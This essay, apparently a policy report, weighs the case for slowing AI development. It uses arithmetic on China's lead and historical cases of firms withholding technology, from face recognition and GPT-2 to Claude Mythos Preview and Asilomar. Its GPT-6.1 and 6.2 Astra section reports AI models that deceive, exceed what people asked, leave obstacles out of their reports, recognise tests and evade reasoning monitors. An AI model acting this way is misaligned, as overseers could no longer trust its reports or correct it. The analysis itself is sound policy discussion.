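Suppose AI would eventually save 10 million lives a year, and a slowdown put this off by six months. The delay would lead to 5 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, it would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 5 million / 8 billion, or about 0.06 percentage points. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Even if the chance were 1%, the delay would only need to remove about a sixteenth of it. But someone who thinks extinction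 is far less likely than 1%, or who expects the companies to waste the time, could reasonably oppose the delay.

The Trump administration's main objection is that a slowdown would help China. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out an American pause, saying "the Chinese won't pause". He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters". Donald Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot".

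Bessent's argument is strong against a long American pause that China doesn't join, but weaker against a short one, especially if America's lead is as large as Trump says. It also assumes that the main danger is the wrong country controlling AI. If the danger is that nobody can control it, an American superintelligence would be no safer than a Chinese one.

China might also agree to limits. Sanders compares the problem to nuclear arms control, in which Ronald Reagan reached a treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Amodei says the White House has so far taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. That is useful, but much less than a joint pause.

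### Regulatory capture

David Sacks made his charge of regulatory capture on September 12, 2026, when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) took up his argument that companies don't need the government's permission to slow down. That is true of a company acting alone, but people dispute whether rivals would need an antitrust exemption to slow down together.

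Safety rules can protect large companies because much of the cost of complying doesn't depend on a company's size. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a company with $50 million in revenue would spend all of it. Amodei's plan exempts companies far from the frontier, which protects most start-ups. But a newcomer would face the full cost just as it became good enough to compete.

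Other parts of his plan don't look like capture. Amodei wants states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and he says that complying with the rules should not protect companies from liability, as Mowshowitz quotes him. Both positions could be expensive for Anthropic. A company that wanted protection would probably ask for one weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits.

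OpenAI's record is less reassuring. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed to its efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. He accused technology companies of having long said one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. This lobbying is a good reason to distrust OpenAI's public statements, but it is odd evidence of regulatory capture, since the company was opposing the rules.

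Sacks's challenge is a fair test of the companies' sincerity, and both have since slowed some of their work without waiting for a law. But the test can't show whether regulation is a good idea. A company may be unable to delay as long alone as it would if its rivals had to wait too. Likewise, Anthropic could profit from a rule and still be right that the public needs it. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, takes the middle view that AI needs regulation but Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design it.

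### How much time a lead provides

Amodei concedes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. According to Parekh, he thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. This is one executive's estimate, and he has a commercial interest in restrictions on Chinese competitors, but it gives a rough idea of how long a slowdown could last.

Let *L* be the American lead, measured in months of progress at today's speed. Let *s* be the new American speed and *c* the Chinese speed, both as multiples of today's speed. If *c* is greater than *s*, China catches up after *L* / (*c* − *s*) months.

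| American speed | Chinese speed | Catches up with a 6-month lead | Catches up with a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full pause) | 1 | 6 months | 12 months |
| ½ | 1 | 12 months | 24 months |
| ¾ | 1 | 24 months | 48 months |
| ½ | ¾ | 24 months | 48 months |
| ½ | ½ | Never | Never |

Halving the American pace would therefore be safe for one to two years even if China didn't slow down. Slowing China by a quarter would double that time. This is why Amodei combines his domestic rules with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. He also wants to stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely.

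Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, but the calculation treats them as independent. Companies that are behind can copy from the leaders, for example by distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. If American companies slow down, their competitors have less to copy, so the lead may last longer than the table shows. Amodei wants a crackdown on distillation and better protection against theft. A Senate bill introduced in August 2026 is meant to stop foreign adversaries from extracting key technical features of closed American models, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5252 (119th) Legislative Design*.

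Export controls could also make an agreement harder to reach, because China may see little reason to cooperate with a country trying to hold it back. Amodei wants to negotiate on safety while keeping the controls in place. Rivals did something similar with the Cold War treaties, but each side then had weapons that the other wanted to limit. If China is clearly behind, it has less to offer.

### Companies that don't join

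An agreement among the leading companies can fail because of a domestic competitor as well as a foreign one. In June 2026 Scientific American quoted a sceptic who said "Elon Musk would never slow down." Three months later Musk endorsed Amodei's essay. Endorsing an essay is easy, so he may not have meant it, but an American law would bind him either way.

Foreign companies are harder to deal with, especially if they publish their weights, as China's DeepSeek did with R1. The Sanders and Casar bill would forbid Americans to possess a banned system, so it could in principle cover a downloaded foreign model. That would be very hard to enforce once thousands of people had copies, and the law would not stop attackers in other countries.

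If outsiders are six to twelve months behind, the leaders can keep a dangerous capability out of general use for about that long. For some capabilities the gap may be much smaller. The security specialists who defended Fable 5 in June argued that Chinese models could already do the work that had alarmed the White House. Once outsiders have caught up, companies that still withhold the capability lose sales without giving the public much protection, so they have a good reason to leave the agreement.

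How much the outsiders matter also depends on the danger. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if it is a year behind the best ones, so an agreement that leaves out its developer only delays the danger. If the main worry is losing control of the most capable systems, a developer a year behind is much less of a problem, and an agreement among the few frontier companies could work while the others stay behind.

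## What happened when single firms held back

When one company has withheld a technology, others have sometimes taken years to supply it and sometimes only weeks. By 2011 Google had built, but withheld, a tool that could name a stranger from a photograph. American police didn't start buying one from Clearview AI until 2019. In 2026 OpenAI took about five weeks to match a withheld Anthropic model on a British hacking test. The length of the delay seems to have depended about as much on whether rivals were willing to sell the technology as on whether they could build it.

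### Naming strangers from a photograph

Facebook and Google each built a tool for searching photographs by face and judged it too risky to offer to the public. Clearview, an American start-up, later copied billions of photographs of people from websites and let police search them. An officer uploads a picture of a face and gets back other pictures of the same person, with links to where they appeared. Kashmir Hill of the *New York Times* revealed this to the public in January 2020. She explains in WHYY's *Face Recognition and What it Means for Our Privacy* that she learned about the Facebook and Google tools after first assuming that Clearview had made a technical breakthrough.

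In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, spoke about the company's decision to hold back face recognition, according to Fast Company Middle East. That December the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, held a conference on the technology. Attendees, including people from Facebook and Google, agreed that companies should not distribute software that identifies faces, according to getAbstract's summary of Hill's book.

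They feared that a customer could photograph a stranger in a bar and find out at once where that person lived, or that a government could pick out protesters in a crowd, as described in the book extract *I’d never seen such an audacious attack on anonymity before* in Live Science. But there was no penalty for breaking the understanding, and companies that hadn't attended had no reason to feel bound by it. In 2016 the Russian company NtechLab launched FindFace, an app that matched snapshots to profiles on the social network VKontakte. Three years later the Indiana State Police became the first police force to subscribe to Clearview, for $49,500 a year.

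Google and Facebook did not then sell their own tools, though the replaceability argument might lead one to expect that they would. Along with LinkedIn and Venmo, they sent Clearview letters demanding that it stop (Hill, 2021, *Clearview AI scraped the internet to build a facial-recognition tool*). Google's and Facebook's tools were still unreleased in September 2023, according to IAPP's *Facebook, Google may have unreleased biometrics capabilities* (2023). Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer of Facebook's parent company Meta, had told staff in 2021 that wide access to such technology was "a debate we need to have with the public".

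Lawmakers did little in the eight years between the conference and Clearview's first police customer. Hill thinks everyone who advanced the technology assumed that someone else would protect the public from it. In the Harvard Gazette's *How facial recognition app poses threat to privacy, civil liberties* (2023), she complained that there was still no federal law addressing what Clearview had done. The law that hurt the company most was a 2008 Illinois statute restricting the collection of face scans, passed before Clearview's product existed. In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit under that statute by agreeing not to sell its database to most private companies in the US. It went on selling to police, who have used it to identify people who stormed the Capitol on January 6, 2021.

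As Hill remarks, neither Google nor Facebook has a reputation for protecting privacy, so they may have had other motives. Facebook had an obvious one, since users in Illinois sued it over software that suggested names for the faces in their photos, and it settled for $650 million. Both companies also earned their money from advertising and gave up little by not offering face search. That makes their refusal weaker evidence of principle, but it also helps explain why the refusal lasted.

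### Sales to the police

Three large companies restricted police use of face recognition in separate announcements over four days in June 2020, about two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. On June 8 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose face recognition software. On June 10 Amazon barred police from using the face recognition in Rekognition, its image-analysis service, for a year. Microsoft said on June 11 that it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it.

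They worried about misuse, such as the surveillance of demonstrators, and about mistakes. Hill describes a man whom police arrested and held overnight after software mistook him for someone else. MIT researchers had found in 2019 that Amazon's software misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women about 31% of the time. Amazon objected that guessing a person's sex is a different task from matching a face.

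In 2020 Amazon paused police use of its facial recognition software, Rekognition, for a year, hoping to give Congress time to write rules. Congress wrote none, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the pause until further notice. In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project that used Rekognition to search images and video for things such as weapons and nudity. Amazon told the news site FedScoop that it had only ever barred police from comparing faces in criminal investigations, and that nothing in the disclosure showed a breach. That may be right, but many people who read the 2020 announcement probably thought it covered more.

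IBM's promise turned out to be even narrower. The Verge reported that in 2023 IBM signed a £54.7 million contract to build the British government a biometrics system that would match faces for immigration officials and police. IBM replied that it still didn't sell general-purpose face recognition and that the British system wasn't for mass surveillance. Microsoft, by contrast, tightened the terms of the service through which it sells OpenAI's models in May 2024, explicitly banning face recognition by or for American police departments.

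Police could still buy face recognition after some firms stopped selling it to them. Specialist suppliers such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview, which had much more police business to lose, kept selling. The firms that stopped were mostly those with other products to sell. CNBC reported at the time that face recognition had not brought IBM significant revenue.

### GPT-2

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest of the four versions, about a twelfth the size of the largest, and withheld the training data. OpenAI feared that people would use the largest model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam.

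Several outside groups soon made copies. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said in June that he had reproduced the largest version and would publish it, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. On August 22, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, released a model of the same size. They had trained it with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing from Google, *Wired* reported. They argued that almost anyone interested could do the same, and that a public copy would help people study defences. This fits Bostrom and colleagues' account of the unilateralist's curse quite well, since Leahy's restraint did not prevent a release once somebody else disagreed with him.

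OpenAI still waited until November 5 to publish its own largest version. The nine-month delay allowed time to study the risks. Researchers at Cornell surveyed readers, who gave the largest model's writing an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the next-largest model's 6.72. Researchers at Middlebury showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised the largest model's text about 95% of the time, but did not think it was accurate enough to use alone.

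OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Earlier in the year it had found people discussing misuse on public forums, but not doing it. Critics who thought the alarm excessive could take this as proof, though OpenAI could answer that it had published the dangerous version last and had had little time to see how people used it. Later events favour the critics on this point, since people have had free access to far more capable models and it is hard to name a serious harm that withholding GPT-2 for a few more months would have prevented.

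Many researchers suspected a publicity stunt, and some complained that they could not check OpenAI's claims without the model. A month after the announcement, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, which gave it a commercial reason to be less open, whatever its original motive. In 2020 it sold access to GPT-3, the next model, through its own servers, and it did not publish the weights of another language model until August 2025. OpenAI did persuade a few other developers of language models to follow its example for a while. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI said they would also release their models in stages.

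### Chatbots before ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot well before most people had heard of one. Two of its researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, helped build Meena, which Google described in a January 2020 paper, and its successor LaMDA, announced in May 2021. They wanted to release the chatbot to the public. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that executives refused because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. In 2022 Google let small groups try a limited version.

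The chatbot's own statements, which could be false or offensive, were a bigger danger here than deliberate misuse by its users. Google also feared for its reputation. CNBC reported that, weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Google executives told staff the company had more to lose than a start-up if a chatbot gave people wrong answers. A less flattering explanation is that Google held back because a chatbot that answers questions directly could take customers from search, which paid for nearly everything else at the company.

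De Freitas and Shazeer left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, whose chatbot opened to the public in September 2022. Google's refusal therefore helped create a competitor, which critics of lone refusals warn can happen. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, and Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public less than four months later, on March 21, 2023. Bard's first advertisement contained a factual error, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google's caution about its reputation had been reasonable, but the company now also had to worry about a rival.

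Anthropic had trained its first Claude by the spring of 2022, but said it kept the model in-house for a different reason, to avoid speeding up the race to build more capable AI. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company wrote that it had used the model for safety research first and began to release it once "the gap between it and the public state of the art" was smaller. Claude went on sale on March 14, 2023, about a year after it was ready and fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same day, after spending six months making it safer.

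It's hard to say what Anthropic's year of restraint achieved. The company studied how to train and test chatbots during that time, and others have found some of the research useful. But the delay could not hold back the race after OpenAI had started it, and it let OpenAI become well known first. A sceptic could add that Anthropic, founded only in 2021, may not have been ready to serve millions of customers anyway. Still, it gave up the chance to launch the first popular chatbot, which is more than nearly any other company has lost by holding back a product.

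### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it would not make the model generally available because of the risk to computer security. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* reports that in internal tests the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and worked out how to exploit them. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks from flaws in the Firefox browser, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to look for flaws overnight and had finished attack code by morning.

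Anthropic instead used Project Glasswing to give access to organisations that could repair the software, including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic feared misuse, and this fear, unlike the fears about GPT-2, was based on something outsiders could measure.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network. Of the institute's tests at the time, this was the hardest on which any model had made real progress. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16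 for Opus 4.6. But the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-protected network.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon finished the same attack, also in three of ten attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The institute published that result on May 13, judging by the date in Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. So a rival had reached similar ability at most 36 days after Anthropic's announcement. The true gap was probably shorter, since the institute had published some findings on GPT-5.5 around the beginning of May.

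The institute had a newer version of Mythos Preview by then, and it finished the attack in six of ten attempts. This is weak evidence of a lead, because if the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large in the newer Mythos's favour would still appear about one time in eight. The newer Mythos also finished the institute's other simulated network in three of ten attempts, which is stronger evidence because no model had finished that network before. The two models did almost equally well on the six longest tasks in a separate set of hacking problems. Mythos solved all six every time, while GPT-5.5 solved five every time and the sixth as well once the institute removed a limit on how much text it could process.

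OpenAI followed Anthropic's approach to releasing models as well as its technical progress. It offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version built for security work, only to vetted experts, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, and soon did the same with GPT-5.5-Cyber. In August it said it could no longer rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached OpenAI's highest risk level for hacking, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). It released that model to businesses first so that they could fix their own security weaknesses. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared this step to Anthropic's. OpenAI was probably both copying a good practice and selling a competing product to the same cautious customers.

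#### What defenders did with nine weeks

Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale on June 9, nine weeks after the announcement. Glasswing's partners were supposed to use the time to find and repair flaws in critical software. Programmers repaired the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. The AI Security Institute wrote in May that defenders had reported significant advances in finding flaws with recent models.

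But finding a flaw protects users only after someone fixes it and they install the fix. Axios reported that in one test Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a Windows flaw that was already public, so an attacker with a similar model could easily attack users who put off an update. A commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that hundreds of millions of small devices can't easily receive updates. A longer delay would have given people more time to fix software and install the fixes, but it would have done little for those devices.

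Sceptics on Reddit doubted Anthropic's motive from the start. Some recalled GPT-2 and called the announcement marketing. Others guessed that the model was too expensive to run, or not good enough at other work. The British tests are evidence against the claim that Anthropic invented the danger, but they don't show why it withheld the model. Some evidence supports the guess about cost. When the White House asked Anthropic in the spring not to give more organisations access, one of its reported worries was that the company lacked the computing power to serve both them and the government, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Fable 5 then went on sale at twice the price of Anthropic's Opus models. Anthropic had also built new safeguards by then, so its actions are consistent with both a shortage of chips and a real concern about hackers.

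#### The government steps in

The White House had no legal power to enforce its spring request. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime" (quoted by Transformer). Anthropic could have ignored the request, but it would have risked worsening its already poor relations with the government. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" because it refused to supply a model without limits on its use for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

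On June 12, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the government moved from asking Anthropic to ordering it to cut off foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. The Commerce Department relied on export controls, which restrict sending sensitive technology abroad, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes that the government did not publish the order, so outsiders had to rely largely on Anthropic's account of it.

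According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the suspension was the first time a government's intervention had led a company to suspend general access to a model. Anthropic had chosen when to stop withholding a model of this class, and officials overruled it within days. Anthropic planned to restore access from July 1, which left the public without the model for more than two weeks. The government also required OpenAI to show officials its three GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July, though nobody had accused OpenAI of releasing anything too early.

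### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Ray reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back for directions. This is misalignment, meaning that the model itself pursues something other than what its makers and users want, so it can do harm even if no criminal gets hold of it.

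OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, but the gap in its product line lasted only seven weeks. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17. By OpenAI's figures, it scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work than GPT-6 Astra, the model then on sale, at less than a third of the cost.

It is less clear whether they had something more trustworthy. In OpenAI's own safety report, reviewed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet.

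Mowshowitz already thought GPT-6 Astra was badly misaligned. He argues that an equal score on such tests now means alignment has got worse, because a model that recognises a test can behave better in it than it would elsewhere. If he is right, OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra to too low a standard. But withholding a model that fails to meet even that standard is better than selling it, and OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing unflattering results about the replacement.

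OpenAI's decision to shelve the model could be seen as ordinary quality control, since businesses don't want an AI agent with access to their email and accounts to lie to them. The decision came sixteen days after David Sacks had dared the company to slow down. The motive matters less than usual here, because shelving the model was the right decision for both business and public safety.

### Why rivals follow, or don't

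When a company withholds a model for fear of misuse, its rivals will usually soon have models with the same dangerous ability. The company therefore faces the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which releasing is worth 1 point more than holding back, whatever the rival does.

Misalignment changes the payoffs. Suppose customers would abandon a firm whose model deceives them, and the firm would lose 2 points as a result. Releasing the model is then worth 1 point less than withholding it, so the firm does better to withhold it whatever its rival does. Any loss above 1 point has the same effect, as with the legal penalty in the earlier example. A rival with a well-behaved model has no reason to withhold it, and the public loses nothing if the rival releases it, since that doesn't put the faulty model into use.

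But customers can only punish faults they notice. If they have a one-in-four chance of discovering the deception, the firm's expected loss falls from 2 points to half a point, and releasing is again the better choice for it. Models that behave well in tests and badly afterwards make discovery less likely. A firm also doesn't bear most of the damage if its model harms strangers rather than customers, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked outside computer systems.

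Google's decision to withhold LaMDA fits this pattern too. Google expected customers to react badly to a chatbot that made things up. After ChatGPT became enormously popular despite making things up, that risk looked much smaller, and Google released its own chatbot within four months.

| Withheld technology | Danger | How long | What rivals did | Use of the time | Other possible motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
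| Face search (Google, Facebook) | Misuse by stalkers and governments | From 2011 or earlier to at least 2023 | NtechLab launched an app in 2016; Clearview sold to police from 2019 | Congress passed no law | Lawsuits; little revenue at stake |
| Face recognition for police (IBM, Amazon, Microsoft) | Misuse and mistaken matches | From June 2020; IBM took a British contract in 2023 | Specialist suppliers kept selling | Congress passed no law | IBM earned little from it |
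| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Misuse for fake news and spam | 9 months | Two graduates published a copy after 6 months | Studies of misuse and detection | Publicity |
| LaMDA (Google) | False or offensive answers | Nearly 2 years from announcement to Bard | OpenAI released ChatGPT | Limited public trials | Reputation; search revenue |
| First Claude (Anthropic) | Speeding up the AI race | About a year | OpenAI released ChatGPT | Safety research | Limited capacity to serve customers |
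| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Misuse for hacking | 9 weeks, until a version with safeguards | OpenAI matched it on one test within 36 days and restricted its own security models | Partners looked for flaws to repair | Publicity; shortage of computing power |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Misalignment | Never released; successor after 7 weeks | Had no need to follow | A replacement model | Product quality; public pressure |

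## Joint restraint in biology and biotechnology

Rival scientists and companies in biology have sometimes managed to hold back together. In 1974 eleven researchers asked molecular biologists around the world to stop two kinds of genetic experiment, and as far as anyone knows everyone complied. Since 2015 scientists have urged one another not to create babies with edited genes, but one researcher did so anyway. Monsanto promised in 1999 not to sell crops whose seeds won't grow. In 2009 five large firms that make DNA to order agreed to check what their customers were buying.

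| | Who had to hold back | How visible a breach was | What holding back cost | Law behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Leading laboratories in at least 13 countries | Low until the work was published | About seven months' delay | None during the pause; conditions on federal grants afterwards |
| Heritable genome editing, since 2015 | Any laboratory able to edit and implant embryos | Low until someone announced a birth | Little for most gene-therapy companies; the whole business for some start-ups | Bans in many countries, but not all |
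| Sterile seeds, since 1999 | A few large seed companies | High, because farmers would notice | Little, since the product was years from sale | A non-binding UN recommendation; bans in a few countries |
| Screening of DNA orders, since 2009 | 5 firms at first, 23 by 2022 | Low unless someone placed test orders | Staff time, delays and some lost orders | Mostly voluntary guidance |

### The pause on recombinant DNA

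Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into the bacterium *E. coli*. The virus could cause tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist who heard about the plan, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other scientists and then postponed the experiment (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

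Berg's decision did not stop anyone else. In 1972 researchers found an enzyme that cut DNA into pieces that were easy to join. By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco, had used it to put new combinations of antibiotic-resistance genes into *E. coli*. Scientists who heard about this at a conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the academy asked Berg to do it.

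In July 1974, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that such bacteria didn't already have. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Scientists could go on with most other work, though Berg's group advised them to think carefully before putting animal DNA into bacteria.

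Berg and his co-signatories admitted that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile research. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for most American biomedical research, to draw up guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. The pause was probably easier to accept because it covered only a small part of the field and scientists knew roughly when they would review it.

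Many scientists protested, but the pause was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, stopped experiments he had already begun and sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum asking for tighter limits. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, complained that the letter was pompous. The version in *Nature* omitted a word, which made it seem that Berg's group wanted to ban his long-standing research.

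Nobody inspected laboratories, so "universally observed" means only that no breach came to light. But biologists had little to gain from a secret breach, because scientists earn credit by publishing first, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have exposed whoever did it. A company can profit from an AI model by using it privately, so a company that broke an AI pause might not reveal itself in this way.

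An earlier and much smaller agreement among biologists had worked less well. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, was reluctant to share some hybrid viruses unless the recipients promised to take precautions. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, listed ways he could force Lewis to share them. NIH later backed Lewis and made outside researchers sign an agreement, but Fredrickson reports that some did not keep to it. Compliance was hard to check because published papers show which experiments scientists did, but not how carefully they handled the viruses.

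### Asilomar and the American guidelines

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 90 were American and the rest came from 12 other countries. They spent most of three days on technical talks and proposals from working groups, which disagreed about how dangerous the work was. On the third evening a law professor described how people could sue them after an accident and remarked that the secretary of labor might end up controlling their research. Fredrickson thinks the lawyers' talks made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves.

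The next morning they agreed overwhelmingly to resume work with safeguards. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, among them Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the letter asking for the pause. Cohen protested that he couldn't support a statement whose wording he hadn't seen.

The statement matched precautions to the supposed danger of each experiment. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed laboratories, and others were biological, such as weakened bacteria that would die if they escaped. A few experiments remained off limits. The following day, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

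Donald Fredrickson, who became director of NIH in 1975, remembered that by 1976 the Asilomar agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists" (Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*). The full guidelines NIH published that June were stricter than the Asilomar statement. They set four levels of physical containment, the highest of which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. They also set three levels of biological containment, the middle of which required bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

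The guidelines weren't law, so NIH could enforce them only by withdrawing funding, which was a serious threat to a university laboratory. Other federal agencies applied the same rules to the scientists they funded. Members of Congress proposed a dozen bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978, and scientists lobbied hard against them. None passed, although several states and towns adopted their own rules, according to Johnson (1982), *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*.

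### Companies outside the rules

A company that took no federal money could ignore the guidelines. Johnson reports that most chose to follow them, and the Office of Technology Assessment's *Impacts of Applied Genetics* found no evidence in 1981 that any had failed to. That finding is limited evidence of compliance, since NIH had no authority to enforce the rules in industry. But companies had reasons to comply, because Congress was considering laws that would have bound them, and a scandal would have made those laws more likely.

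Genentech found a legal way around the guidelines. Boyer founded the company with an investor, Robert Swanson, in April 1976, and wanted to make human insulin in bacteria. To clone the natural human gene, he would have needed one of the most secure laboratories. Genentech instead paid chemists to build an artificial copy, which the guidelines did not cover. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, argues that the guidelines helped determine who cloned the insulin gene first. Genentech's workaround seems fair, because the guidelines were meant to guard against unknown fragments of animal and viral DNA, which a gene built from scratch doesn't contain.

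In early 1977 a researcher in a competing laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules by cloning the rat insulin gene with a plasmid (a ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria) that NIH had not yet certified. The laboratory discovered the mistake on February 4 but kept working with the clones before eventually destroying them. It then published a paper that named a different, certified plasmid. Some people doubted that account because it would mean the laboratory had finished the work within three weeks of that plasmid's certification.

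By 1981, the Office of Technology Assessment knew of only three violations of the NIH rules, none of them dangerous. It could not tell whether other scientists were obeying the rules or breaking them undetected. A journalist who spent three months in a university laboratory wrote that among the younger researchers it "seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules." Scientists apparently complied much less strictly during the race for insulin than during the short pause, when they had only two things to avoid and nobody was close to a valuable drug.

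The field already had commercial interests during the pause. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, four months after both men signed the letter. The application did not break the pause, because it covered work they had already done. But Berg feared that publicity about the patent would disrupt the discussion of safety, and few people at Asilomar knew of it. Stanford said it could use the patent to make companies follow the safety rules, but Yi finds little evidence that this worked.

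### Why the rules were later relaxed

NIH loosened the guidelines at the end of 1978. In January 1980 it lowered the requirements for many experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which scientists used in about 80% of all studies, and in 1981 it exempted work with that strain. By 1985 almost all recombinant DNA experiments were exempt, according to the National Academies.

The main reason was that scientists had learned more. Experts meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 concluded that the laboratory strain was very unlikely to turn into one that could cause an epidemic. Researchers also discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria can't process, so a stray animal gene was less likely to work inside a bacterium. Fredrickson wrote in 1991 that none of the feared hazards had appeared.

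Scientists and companies also wanted to get on with their work. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how American and European officials coordinated to relax the rules, and how the 1978 guidelines suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. Yi believes commercial ambitions contributed to the loosening. They may explain some of its speed, but the evidence about the bacteria was good, and the safety record since then supports the decision.

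The scientists who called the pause couldn't have foreseen that record, which people sometimes cite to show that the pause was unnecessary. They lost only about seven months on a small part of their work. The guidelines are easier to criticise, because they began without a proper procedure for changing them and so barely changed for two and a half years while the science advanced. A body that expects to learn more about a danger should decide in advance how it will update its rules.

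### Who chose the questions

At the opening session of the Asilomar conference, David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the audience not to discuss the genetic engineering of people or military use. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at MIT who wanted to talk about eugenics and about who controls research, but decided against it. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists couldn't regulate their own work wisely without the public. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

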